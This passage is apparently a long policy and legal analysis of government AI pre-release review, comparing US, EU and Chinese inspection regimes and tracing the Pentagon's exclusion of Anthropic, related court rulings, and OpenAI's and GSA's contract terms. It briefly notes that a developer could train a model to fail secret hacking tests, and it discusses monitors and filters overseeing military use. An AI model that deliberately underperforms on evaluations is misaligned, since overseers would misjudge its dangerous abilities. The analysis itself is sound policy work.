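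Developers may take part in government testing mainly because staying out looks worse. In June the administration emailed Meta to ask it to submit its models for review. Meta was then the only major American developer without a testing agreement, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Deccan Chronicle. A spokesperson said the company expected to sign one soon (The Next Web, 2026). Meta had promised outside testing in 2023 and might have agreed anyway, but the New York Times report appeared less than two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models.

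### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that they finished on time, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August, and that they agreed to it. The public has not seen the framework. An official told The Next Web that documents of this kind being unclassified did not mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone".

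There are sensible reasons to keep parts of the review process secret. A developer that knew exactly which hacking tasks the NSA used could train a model to fail them, and foreign spies could use a list of trusted partners to find the newest models. These reasons do not justify secrecy about basic matters such as how long a review lasts, who sees the results or how a developer can appeal.

Developers left out of the White House's preview of its AI review framework have the more practical complaint that a small company may not know whether its next model will need a review, while its largest competitors have read the rules and helped write them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely excluded open-source developers.

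Protect Democracy, the group that filed the OpenAI and Google employees' brief, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group supports rigorous testing but objects that officials now choose which products companies can release, through a process that has no basis in legislation.

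The government answered on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the AI pre-release review framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners. On the framework's legal authority, the government pointed only to a draft of an executive order from May.

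One of the government's grounds for withholding the framework was the exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document after that remark, or classified only part of it, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

The secrecy also makes it hard to know whether American testing is compatible with testing elsewhere. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could no longer let Britain's AI Security Institute test a covered model before release, as Anthropic did with Fable. The framework would then prevent testing that Anthropic says made its models safer.

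### Compulsory inspection in Europe and China

Besides the public summary, EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers where their training data came from and how they selected it, and to give it to the Commission on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for severe risks.

If the documents are not enough, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access through the developer's ordinary interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This provision does not mention weights, so a developer could dispute whether it covers them. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under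 the Act's timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission must protect trade secrets, and developers can challenge its fines before the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when it received the Commerce Department's letter. However, European officials do not normally test models before release, so the Commission may learn about a dangerous ability only afterward.

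The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model that the public can buy is still covered if an army also uses it, but a version built only for a defence ministry, as Claude Gov was for American agencies, would most likely be exempt. Anthropic's framework has a similar gap, so a European counterpart of Claude Gov could be covered by neither public regulation nor the developer's published reports.

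China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. When regulators ask, providers must describe their training data, their rules for labelling it, and how their algorithms work, and must supply technical and data support for an inspection. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register.

Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, reviewers check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96% of the sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

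The sampling can show that a corpus is mostly clean, but it is unlikely to find rare dangerous material. If one document in 100,000 explained how to make a pathogen, a sample of 4,000 would include none of them about 96% of the time. The standard also treats political content as a safety risk. Its list of unacceptable material begins with violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state. A model can therefore do well in a Chinese inspection partly because it will not discuss the government's critics.

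| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Officially no | Yes | Yes, if the public can use the service |
| What must they reveal about training data? | Nothing under the order, though officials may ask | A public summary, and further documents on request | Source, scale, type and labelling rules, on request |
| Who tests the model? | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The provider under official standards, and regulators if they choose |
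| Can officials keep a model off the market? | Not under the order, but export controls did so in June | Yes, by a formal decision | Yes, through assessment and registration |
| Are the rules public? | The order is, the framework is not | Yes | Mostly |
| Are purely military models exempt? | The order has no exemption | Most likely | Yes, because the rules cover only public services |

Europe's system gives outsiders the most information about training data and developers the clearest rights. The American system gives officials the earliest look at what a model can do, which matters most if the danger begins at release. China's system has the widest reach, but it shows how easily a government can use safety inspections to control what a model says.

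### When the inspector is also a customer

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department that wanted Claude without Anthropic's two limits also includes the official who decides which of Anthropic's future models count as covered. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned, on the day Trump signed the order, that this discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic.

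An official could use inspection to pressure a developer without writing down a threat. If a new model leads its rivals for three months, a 30-day wait for inspection would take up a third of that lead, and the company might soften its contract terms to avoid a longer wait. Officials could also reject the customers a developer had chosen as trusted partners, or leak an embarrassing test result. Even an honest test could cause trouble if, for example, a model refuses to compile files on protesters. An inspector worried about misuse would count the refusal as a success, but a military buyer might count it as a defect.

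Some evidence from 2026 supports the worry. According to CNBC's sources, as relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), by July the government was deciding which organisations could have early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a choice the companies used to make themselves. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, announcing the return of Fable, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. He did not define "alignment", and he reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

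In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release. It offers no example of such a demand.

There is also good evidence against the idea that officials used the June withdrawal to win the Pentagon dispute:

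- OpenAI had already signed with the Pentagon, yet the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners too, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports. It got permission for a broad launch on 8 July.
- The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, imposed the controls, after a specific technical report.
- In the spring the White House had been looking for ways to let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the supply-chain-risk designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).
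- When the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing and computing power for research. Nothing in those published commitments concerns surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic went on fighting the designation in court.

The treatment of OpenAI is the most persuasive of these, because a government that wanted only to punish Anthropic had no reason to hold back a cooperative rival. The Center for American Progress argues instead that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Both explanations can be true, since officials may have worried about any model that was good at hacking, and OpenAI may have complied more readily because of the June order.

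So far, the public record does not show that anyone traded a release date for concessions on military use, but the record is thin because the letters and the framework are mostly secret. The executive order calls for rules on confidentiality and on how the government may use its access to a model. If the framework forbids testers to share results with the officials who negotiate contracts, much of the worry about such trades would disappear, and publishing that rule would reveal nothing useful to an enemy.

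The overlap takes a different form elsewhere. The Commission has no army, and its powers come with published procedures, so it would find it harder to trade a favourable inspection for military access. The Chinese government has less need to make such a trade because a 2017 law already requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

One advantage of the American arrangement over a purely civilian one is that the NSA probably knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian office, and testers without that knowledge could miss the most dangerous abilities. CAISI is separate from the Pentagon, but the order divided the work among several agencies and did not give CAISI the central role, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The NSA's expertise is a good reason for it to help run the tests, but a much weaker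 reason for its director, who reports to Hegseth, to decide which companies' models need them.

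## What a government can do to a developer that refuses

A developer that refuses the Pentagon can keep its promises if it loses only that customer, but it may not keep them for long if it would lose most of its business. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened Anthropic with measures across this range. Some were plainly within his power. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about his decision to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk, and the government's lawyers later conceded that another measure had no legal basis.

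### Buying elsewhere and ending contracts

A government's mildest response is to buy from another company. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940) that the government may generally choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys.

The Pentagon can also end a contract early. Federal contracts usually let the government do this for its own convenience, and the supplier then recovers its costs for finished work but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. Losing its two-year agreement with the Pentagon would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year in revenue.

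Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government, but her temporary order in March did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and her final ruling in August leaves officials free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

Officials still need a lawful reason to end a contract. Since 1996 the Supreme Court has held that they may not end a contractor's work to punish its speech on public matters, unless the government's interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's right to speak. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

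A harsher step is debarment, which bars a company from federal contracts generally. Other contractors also can't give a debarred company most subcontracts worth more than $45,000, although they can still buy its off-the-shelf products. Agencies must give the company notice and a chance to respond, and they normally debar suppliers for fraud or serious failure to perform. The Pentagon did not try to debar Anthropic, and a disagreement over contract terms would be an unusual reason to do so.

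### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Hegseth instead used two laws that Congress wrote to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Congress wrote Section 3252 when it was worried that a global computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. The legal journal Just Security describes it as a tailored power to override the usual contracting process to protect the most sensitive military systems. Section 4713, part of the 2018 supply-chain law, gives the head of every federal agency a similar power. The two sections have similar definitions that differ in several words.

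| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Specific acts | "sabotage" or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" | The same two, or "extract data" |
| General phrase for other acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Stages of the product's life | From design to maintenance | The same, plus "disposition, or retirement" |
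| What the act would affect | A national security system | Covered information technology, and the information on it |
| General phrase for the effect | "otherwise degrade" its function, use or operation | "otherwise manipulate" its function, use or operation |
| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless national security is urgently at stake |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

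For example, a developer might train its model to refuse to compile lists of protesters and tell the Pentagon so before delivery. Section 3252 would require officials to treat the developer as an adversary and its openly declared refusal as something like sabotage, both of which are difficult. Section 4713 covers "any person", which includes a friendly developer. If "manipulate" simply means to control how something works, the trained refusal manipulates the model's function, whatever the developer intended.

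Lin interpreted section 3252 narrowly, as a law about covert acts and hacking. A Senate committee had said it was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin found no basis to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage Claude. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

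The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found that section 4713 covered Anthropic's conduct. They relied on Claude's trained refusals and on the dispute over the Maduro raid, which they thought had left officials unsure whether Claude would do what the Pentagon needed.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying at the May hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". But an unpredictable model is different from one that somebody has manipulated.

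There is a good argument against the majority's broad reading of "manipulate". The acts listed before it are sabotage, the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and the extraction of data. Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific ones. On that approach, manipulation would have to be hostile, or at least hidden. The broad reading also makes the word "maliciously" almost redundant, because adding an unwanted function without malice would still count as manipulation.

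The majority can reply that Congress had section 3252 in front of it in 2018 and presumably meant something by replacing "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". "Any person" is hard to explain if Congress meant only foreign enemies. But Congress could have wanted to cover a disloyal American supplier without covering one that openly states its terms.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argues that Congress's statements about the 2018 law describe a different kind of threat, though he accepts that they cannot decide a case by themselves.

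The two rulings are therefore legally compatible, because a company can fall outside one definition and inside the other. Their assessments of Anthropic are harder to reconcile. Lin thought Anthropic had been open about its limits and had given no cause to fear sabotage, while the majority thought that those limits, and Claude's past refusals, gave the Pentagon a real reason to doubt the product.

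### Whether the government was punishing speech

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for what it says, even if they could otherwise lawfully act against it. Both courts accepted that the amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety. They considered almost the same events but disagreed about whether those arguments had caused the government's measures.

The majority emphasised how long the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's views. In a passage published by Reason, the judges noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won its 2025 agreement. Negotiations also continued after Amodei's January essay on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term, and the judges concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". They gave little weight to Hegseth's insults on social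 media.

Lin thought the publicity had led the government to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone in the government calling the company a risk, and the private negotiations had stayed respectful. The government's file contains no mention of a supply-chain risk from before the press began covering the dispute. Michael then wrote in his memorandum that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was one reason the risk had grown. He was still trying to reach a deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation, which suggested to Lin that the government would have accepted a quiet agreement once it had made a public example of Anthropic.

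Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism, so the timing doesn't show which one the government punished. Michael's memorandum is direct evidence for Lin's view. The best evidence for the majority's view is that the January essay criticised AI surveillance and weapons at length and brought no punishment.

The courts also applied different tests, and when the evidence is this mixed, the result can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Lin required Anthropic to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. The majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

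Lin was also judging a wider set of measures, including President Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. A fear of sabotaged military software does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, where a security motive is more believable.

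### Notice and procedure

Anthropic learned of the designation after Hegseth made it, and saw the reasons only after it sued. Lin held that this denied the company due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. She thought that with advance notice, Anthropic could have corrected the main mistake in Michael's memorandum by explaining that it had no access to deployed models.

She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had labelled the Chinese laser-sensor maker Hesai a Chinese military company. The appeals court held that officials must normally warn a company before applying such a label and let it answer the unclassified evidence, unless they can show a particular need for urgency.

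In September the D.C. Circuit majority nevertheless found that Anthropic had received a fair process. The Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and its reasons, and had then let it object. Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner that the Pentagon had upheld the designation (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The Pentagon made that decision on 3 June, three months after the exclusion took effect. Anthropic challenged that decision separately (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined the two cases.

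Section 4713 allows an agency to delay notice only when national security urgently requires it. The urgency is hard to see here, since the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and was still negotiating with Anthropic when the exclusion began. Officials could answer that they needed to stop new purchases immediately but could not safely remove the model overnight.

Both laws also require the official to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Under section 3252, he must explain that determination to Congress. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees that didn't discuss any alternative. The Pentagon's rules also call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. He finished it on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin concluded that the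 stated reasons were a pretext.

The government had a plausible reason for thinking that cancelling its own contracts with Anthropic would not be enough. Much of the military uses Claude through other companies' software, so Anthropic could have lost its direct contract and remained in the supply chain as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this concern in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules appear to deal with it.

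### The dissent and the next steps

Judge Karen Henderson, who had sharply criticised the designation at the May hearing, dissented in September because she did not think Anthropic met section 4713's definition of a supply-chain risk. Because that was enough to reject the exclusion, she did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. George H. W. Bush appointed her and Donald Trump appointed both judges in the majority, so the split was not along party lines.

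On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The request was still pending in late November.

Morse bases his prediction that the full court will take the case on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed decisions that had favoured the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to intervene, but appeals courts refuse most requests for a full-court rehearing, and three successes give little indication of how many similar requests failed. A rehearing would not by itself lift the exclusion, which has stayed in force because the court refused in April to suspend it. In that refusal, the judges described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively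 contained risk of financial harm" and were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active military conflict.

In California, Lin denied the government's request to pause her final injunction for seven days. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. The government had already appealed her temporary order there in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The Ninth Circuit could agree with Lin about section 3252 even if the full D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713.

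### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The US government can punish a company by excluding its product, or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply it. Hegseth had threatened to do both. Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because forcing the company to supply Claude would treat it as essential to national security, while excluding it would treat it as a danger.

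The Defense Production Act's main power lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before its other work. In 2020, President Trump used it to order General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators. How much this power would affect an AI company depends on what the government orders.

The government could most easily defend an order for something Anthropic already sells. If the company were short of computing power, the government could probably require it to serve the military before its commercial customers.

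An order to supply the existing Claude Gov without the two limits would be more doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits are regular terms because every version of the policy for the Pentagon's work included them. The government could answer that Anthropic has no regular terms for this customer because it had bargained away most of its restrictions. The rules also let Commerce direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

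The government would find it hardest to order Anthropic to retrain Claude to refuse less. The same rules generally let a supplier reject orders for products it does not supply, and a model with different trained behaviour is arguably a new product. Anthropic could also argue that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects, although how far free-speech law protects model training is unsettled. The Act's power to compel contracts does not extend to employment contracts, so Anthropic's engineers could resign instead of doing the work.

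The Act is better suited to obtaining information. It lets the government demand reports and records, and President Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers of the largest models to report on their training, the security of their weights and their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before any court had reviewed it. A demand for test results would not require a developer to change its usage policy, so it would conflict with far fewer promises than an order to retrain a model.

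Someone who wilfully disobeys an order under the Act can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and the penalties for defying a court could be much heavier.

Most of the Act's powers, including those over orders and information, expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so an order in late 2026 would depend on a later extension. Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead of carrying out his threat to compel it. By September, other companies' models had taken over most of the classified work, so the government would also have found it harder to argue that it needed Claude in particular.

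President Trump made a vaguer threat of compulsion in his post of 27 February. He warned Anthropic to help during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences", but did not name a law. Anthropic had already offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, so there was little left to compel.

### What refusal has cost Anthropic

Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic would have done the most damage. A shipbuilder that used Claude only in its accounts department would have had to stop using it or give up its Navy contracts. The government conceded to Lin that no statute allowed such a ban and did not defend it. But Hegseth had never withdrawn the ban, and several law firms had told clients that they might want to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban quietly, by not giving new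 contracts to companies that ignored it.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that other companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some would have to redesign products that included Claude.

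Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the government enforced every measure in full. Even $2 billion would be about 20 times the yearly value of its agreement with the Pentagon. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because Lin's temporary order blocked the widest measures after 27 days and the remaining exclusion covers only the Pentagon's contracts and its contractors' work for the Pentagon.

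The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had not suffered much, citing an increase in its valuation and reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because her order was already protecting the company by then. The growth suggests that a developer with many commercial customers can survive losing military work, but it cannot show whether Anthropic would have survived Hegseth's original ban.

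### What another developer could refuse

Another developer can still decline to sell to the Pentagon at all, and neither ruling makes that a ground for punishing it. It can also criticise the Pentagon publicly. But if it wants to keep supplying the military while insisting on a limit the Pentagon rejects, it risks exclusion under section 4713.

The appeals court's ruling matters more for that developer than Lin's does. Other judges do not have to follow a district court's ruling, but every challenge under section 4713 must go to the D.C. Circuit. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns the majority's reading, the Pentagon can avoid Lin's objections next time by relying on section 4713 alone.

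The ruling could apply well beyond Anthropic, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Only the dispute over the raid was specific to Anthropic. CCIA argues that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves other contractors less certain of their own status. A court could still treat a developer differently if the developer had disclosed its trained refusals and the Pentagon had accepted them in the contract.

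A developer therefore loses much less by refusing before its model enters the military's systems. If it turns down a first contract, it loses only the sale, and the Pentagon has nothing to remove. Once the model has spread through contractors' products, refusing can also lose the developer those contractors' business. It may later win in court, but that can take months. Anthropic waited six months for Lin's final ruling and 200 days from filing its case for the D.C. Circuit's.

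Anthropic had enough other customers to bear that delay. A startup that earns most of its revenue from defence might not, and even the narrower exclusion that the appeals court upheld could ruin it.

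## Whether contract terms can satisfy both sides

OpenAI's contract of 27 February lets the Pentagon use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow. OpenAI says it still kept all of its own limits. The next day it wrote that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. If OpenAI is right, better drafting might have settled the whole dispute.

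A developer that follows OpenAI's approach can protect its promises in two ways. It can persuade the government to agree in the contract that a particular use falls outside the permission. It can also keep control of the software around the model, so that a forbidden request fails even if the two sides disagree about the wording. OpenAI says it has done both.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI has published the main passages on weapons and surveillance, though not the whole contract.

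| Subject | Operative words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model may not take over those that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |
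| Surveillance, original text | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Monitoring under some constraint, and data on open sale, if that is not "private" |
| Surveillance, amendment announced on 2 March | No intentional use for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" | Files that a model compiles without anyone intending it, and foreigners in the country on temporary visas |

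OpenAI's case rests largely on enforcement. Anthropic had strict wording but no way to check whether the Pentagon followed it. OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud, with a "safety stack" of filters and monitors that it controls and can update. Its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers work alongside the users, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Enforcement could make weaker terms protect people better than strict terms that nobody checks.

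The company also says it wanted to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer and to try to resolve matters with Anthropic, and it told the government it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The term on autonomous weapons is the weakest of those published. OpenAI tells the public that its models will not direct such weapons, but the contract forbids this only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but not human approval of each strike, so the ban may cover few weapons.

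OpenAI argues that running its models in the cloud closes that gap, because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the contract does not provide. The argument is reasonable for a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, but a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre. The arrangement therefore makes autonomous attacks harder without ruling them out.

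The March amendment on surveillance is much stronger. It covers purchased data, which was Amodei's example, and it omits the word "mass", so it could protect even a single American.

However, the amendment begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it bans only surveillance that is already illegal. The mention of purchased data is a good answer to that argument, because agencies can often buy such data legally and the parties would have had little reason to mention it if they meant to ban only illegal surveillance. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger problem because they leave out unintended collection, and Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

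OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. This exclusion would cover the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought Americans' phone location data. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" the exclusion, but the contract language OpenAI published does not include it. If the exclusion is not in the contract, it might be harder to enforce.

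### Objections and replies

Altman negotiated the extra terms after widespread criticism of the vague original wording, according to The Intercept (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that some observers had distrusted the deal before seeing its terms. Hegseth had just refused Anthropic the two limits, so they guessed that whatever he had given OpenAI must be weaker and might be "completely toothless". The amendment is evidence against the harshest version of that guess, because the Pentagon accepted a written limit on data it could otherwise buy and analyse.

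Amodei's charge of "safety theater" was about the technical layer. It would be fair if the Pentagon could overrule the filters or switch them off, but OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over them. A filter can still misjudge a request for the same reasons a trained refusal can. But a monitor that sees every request could detect that a single office had asked the model to match 5,000 phones to names in a week, a pattern that no single prompt would reveal. OpenAI's cleared staff would then need the right to ask what the office was doing.

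If OpenAI has described its powers accurately, it has more control over a live military system than Anthropic ever had. Michael had warned that Anthropic might change Claude's behaviour during a war, yet OpenAI can apparently update its filters at any time. Officials may accept this because they trust a company that has agreed to all lawful uses. The unpublished parts of the contract may also restrict OpenAI's control, so outsiders cannot check the company's account.

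### What is known about other suppliers

Much less is public about the other contracts for classified networks.

| Supplier | What is public or reported | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published passages; a "System Oversight" section that the government redacted | The remaining terms, and who settles disputes about their meaning |
| xAI | A source told Axios that it accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification | The exact wording, and any technical safeguards |
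| Google | The Intercept obtained its 2025 prototype contract, but not its classified one | The permitted uses and any exceptions |
| Nvidia and Reflection AI | The Pentagon names both as suppliers and they specialise in open models | Whether their contracts limit use at all |

It is unclear whether any of them accepted the terms that OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer everyone. OpenAI's technical arrangements would be hard to replicate with an open model, because a customer can run it without the developer's filters.

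### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, tried to write one set of AI terms for all its contracts. It circulated a first draft in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so the project began before Hegseth's ultimatum. The draft that alarmed the industry followed on 6 March, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

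GSA published a much softer revision on 17 June and issued the final text in late September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a policy that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

| | March draft | June revision | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "Any lawful Government purpose", under an irrevocable licence | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order | Probably as in June |
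| Refusals | None based on the developer's "discretionary policies" | No such rule | Probably as in June |
| Conflict with the developer's terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Documentation | Decision-making processes, known biases and test methods, on request | No duty to reveal source code, weights or trade secrets | Test methods still available to the government on request |
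| Training on government data | Banned, except as the contract requires or officials authorise | Banned for improving the contractor's models | Probably as in June |
| Custom models | The government owns them, and the developer keeps the base model | The same | Probably as in June |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final changes in some detail but doesn't mention a return to the March terms on use or refusals, or any change to the ownership of custom models.

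GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have overridden developers' usage policies and filters that they could switch off, but it would not have required them to retrain a model or alter its weights. Commercial Claude could therefore have kept its trained refusals, including the kind that frustrated the CDC, though Anthropic would have had to remove a separate filter that blocked the same questions. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, summarized the draft under the heading "Vendor safety policies are overridden", which is accurate for usage policies and removable filters but not for trained refusals.

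The March draft also let an agency and a contractor agree on different use rights for a particular order. A developer with enough bargaining power could have kept a limit on surveillance, though a small contractor reselling the developer's model probably could not have. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June revision removed this flexibility and required a contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

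The narrower licence matters more. Suppose an agency buys a model to answer letters from taxpayers. Under the March draft, it could have used the model to assemble files on those taxpayers if its lawyers thought this was legal, even if the developer's policy prohibited it. Under the June wording, it may use the model only to answer letters. A developer's ban on mass surveillance then doesn't restrict any use the agency has bought, so the two sides have no conflict.

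Listing the buyer's purposes in the contract is the neatest solution in the published terms, but the buyer must know those purposes in advance. The Pentagon would find such a list hard to write because it wants a general tool for three million people. GSA's clause does not govern the Pentagon's own AI contracts, and Hegseth's January memorandum set a deadline of 8 July for adding "any lawful use" language to those. Civilian purchasing officials dropped a similar demand while the Pentagon was still making its own.

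Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) attributes the June changes to substantial industry pushback. Many contractors had commercial reasons to object, unrelated to safety. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but still thought the duties on developers of open-weight models were unworkable.

The March draft banned contractors from training models on government data except for work the contract required, and it gave the government ownership of models produced by fine-tuning. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model for an agency that ordered one, but could not use the agency's documents to improve its commercial products. When the contract ended, the developer normally had to delete both the data and the custom model from its systems.

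For GSA's customers, that would answer the ownership question that the Pentagon's plan for training on classified data leaves open. The altered weights would still contain the developer's work, but engineers can sometimes store the government's changes in a separate file, which would let each side keep its own part.

GSA's final clause also gives a contractor seven days to report a material change that reduces a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. A Pentagon official who wanted "minimal refusal rates" might welcome some of these changes.

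Critics were relieved by the final text but still had doubts. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT, who called the text a significant improvement but thought an official might still use it to "force the hand of a vendor". The government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody knows exactly what that phrase means. An official could perhaps apply it to a model that raised privacy concerns when asked for a list of protesters.

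### What each kind of term can do

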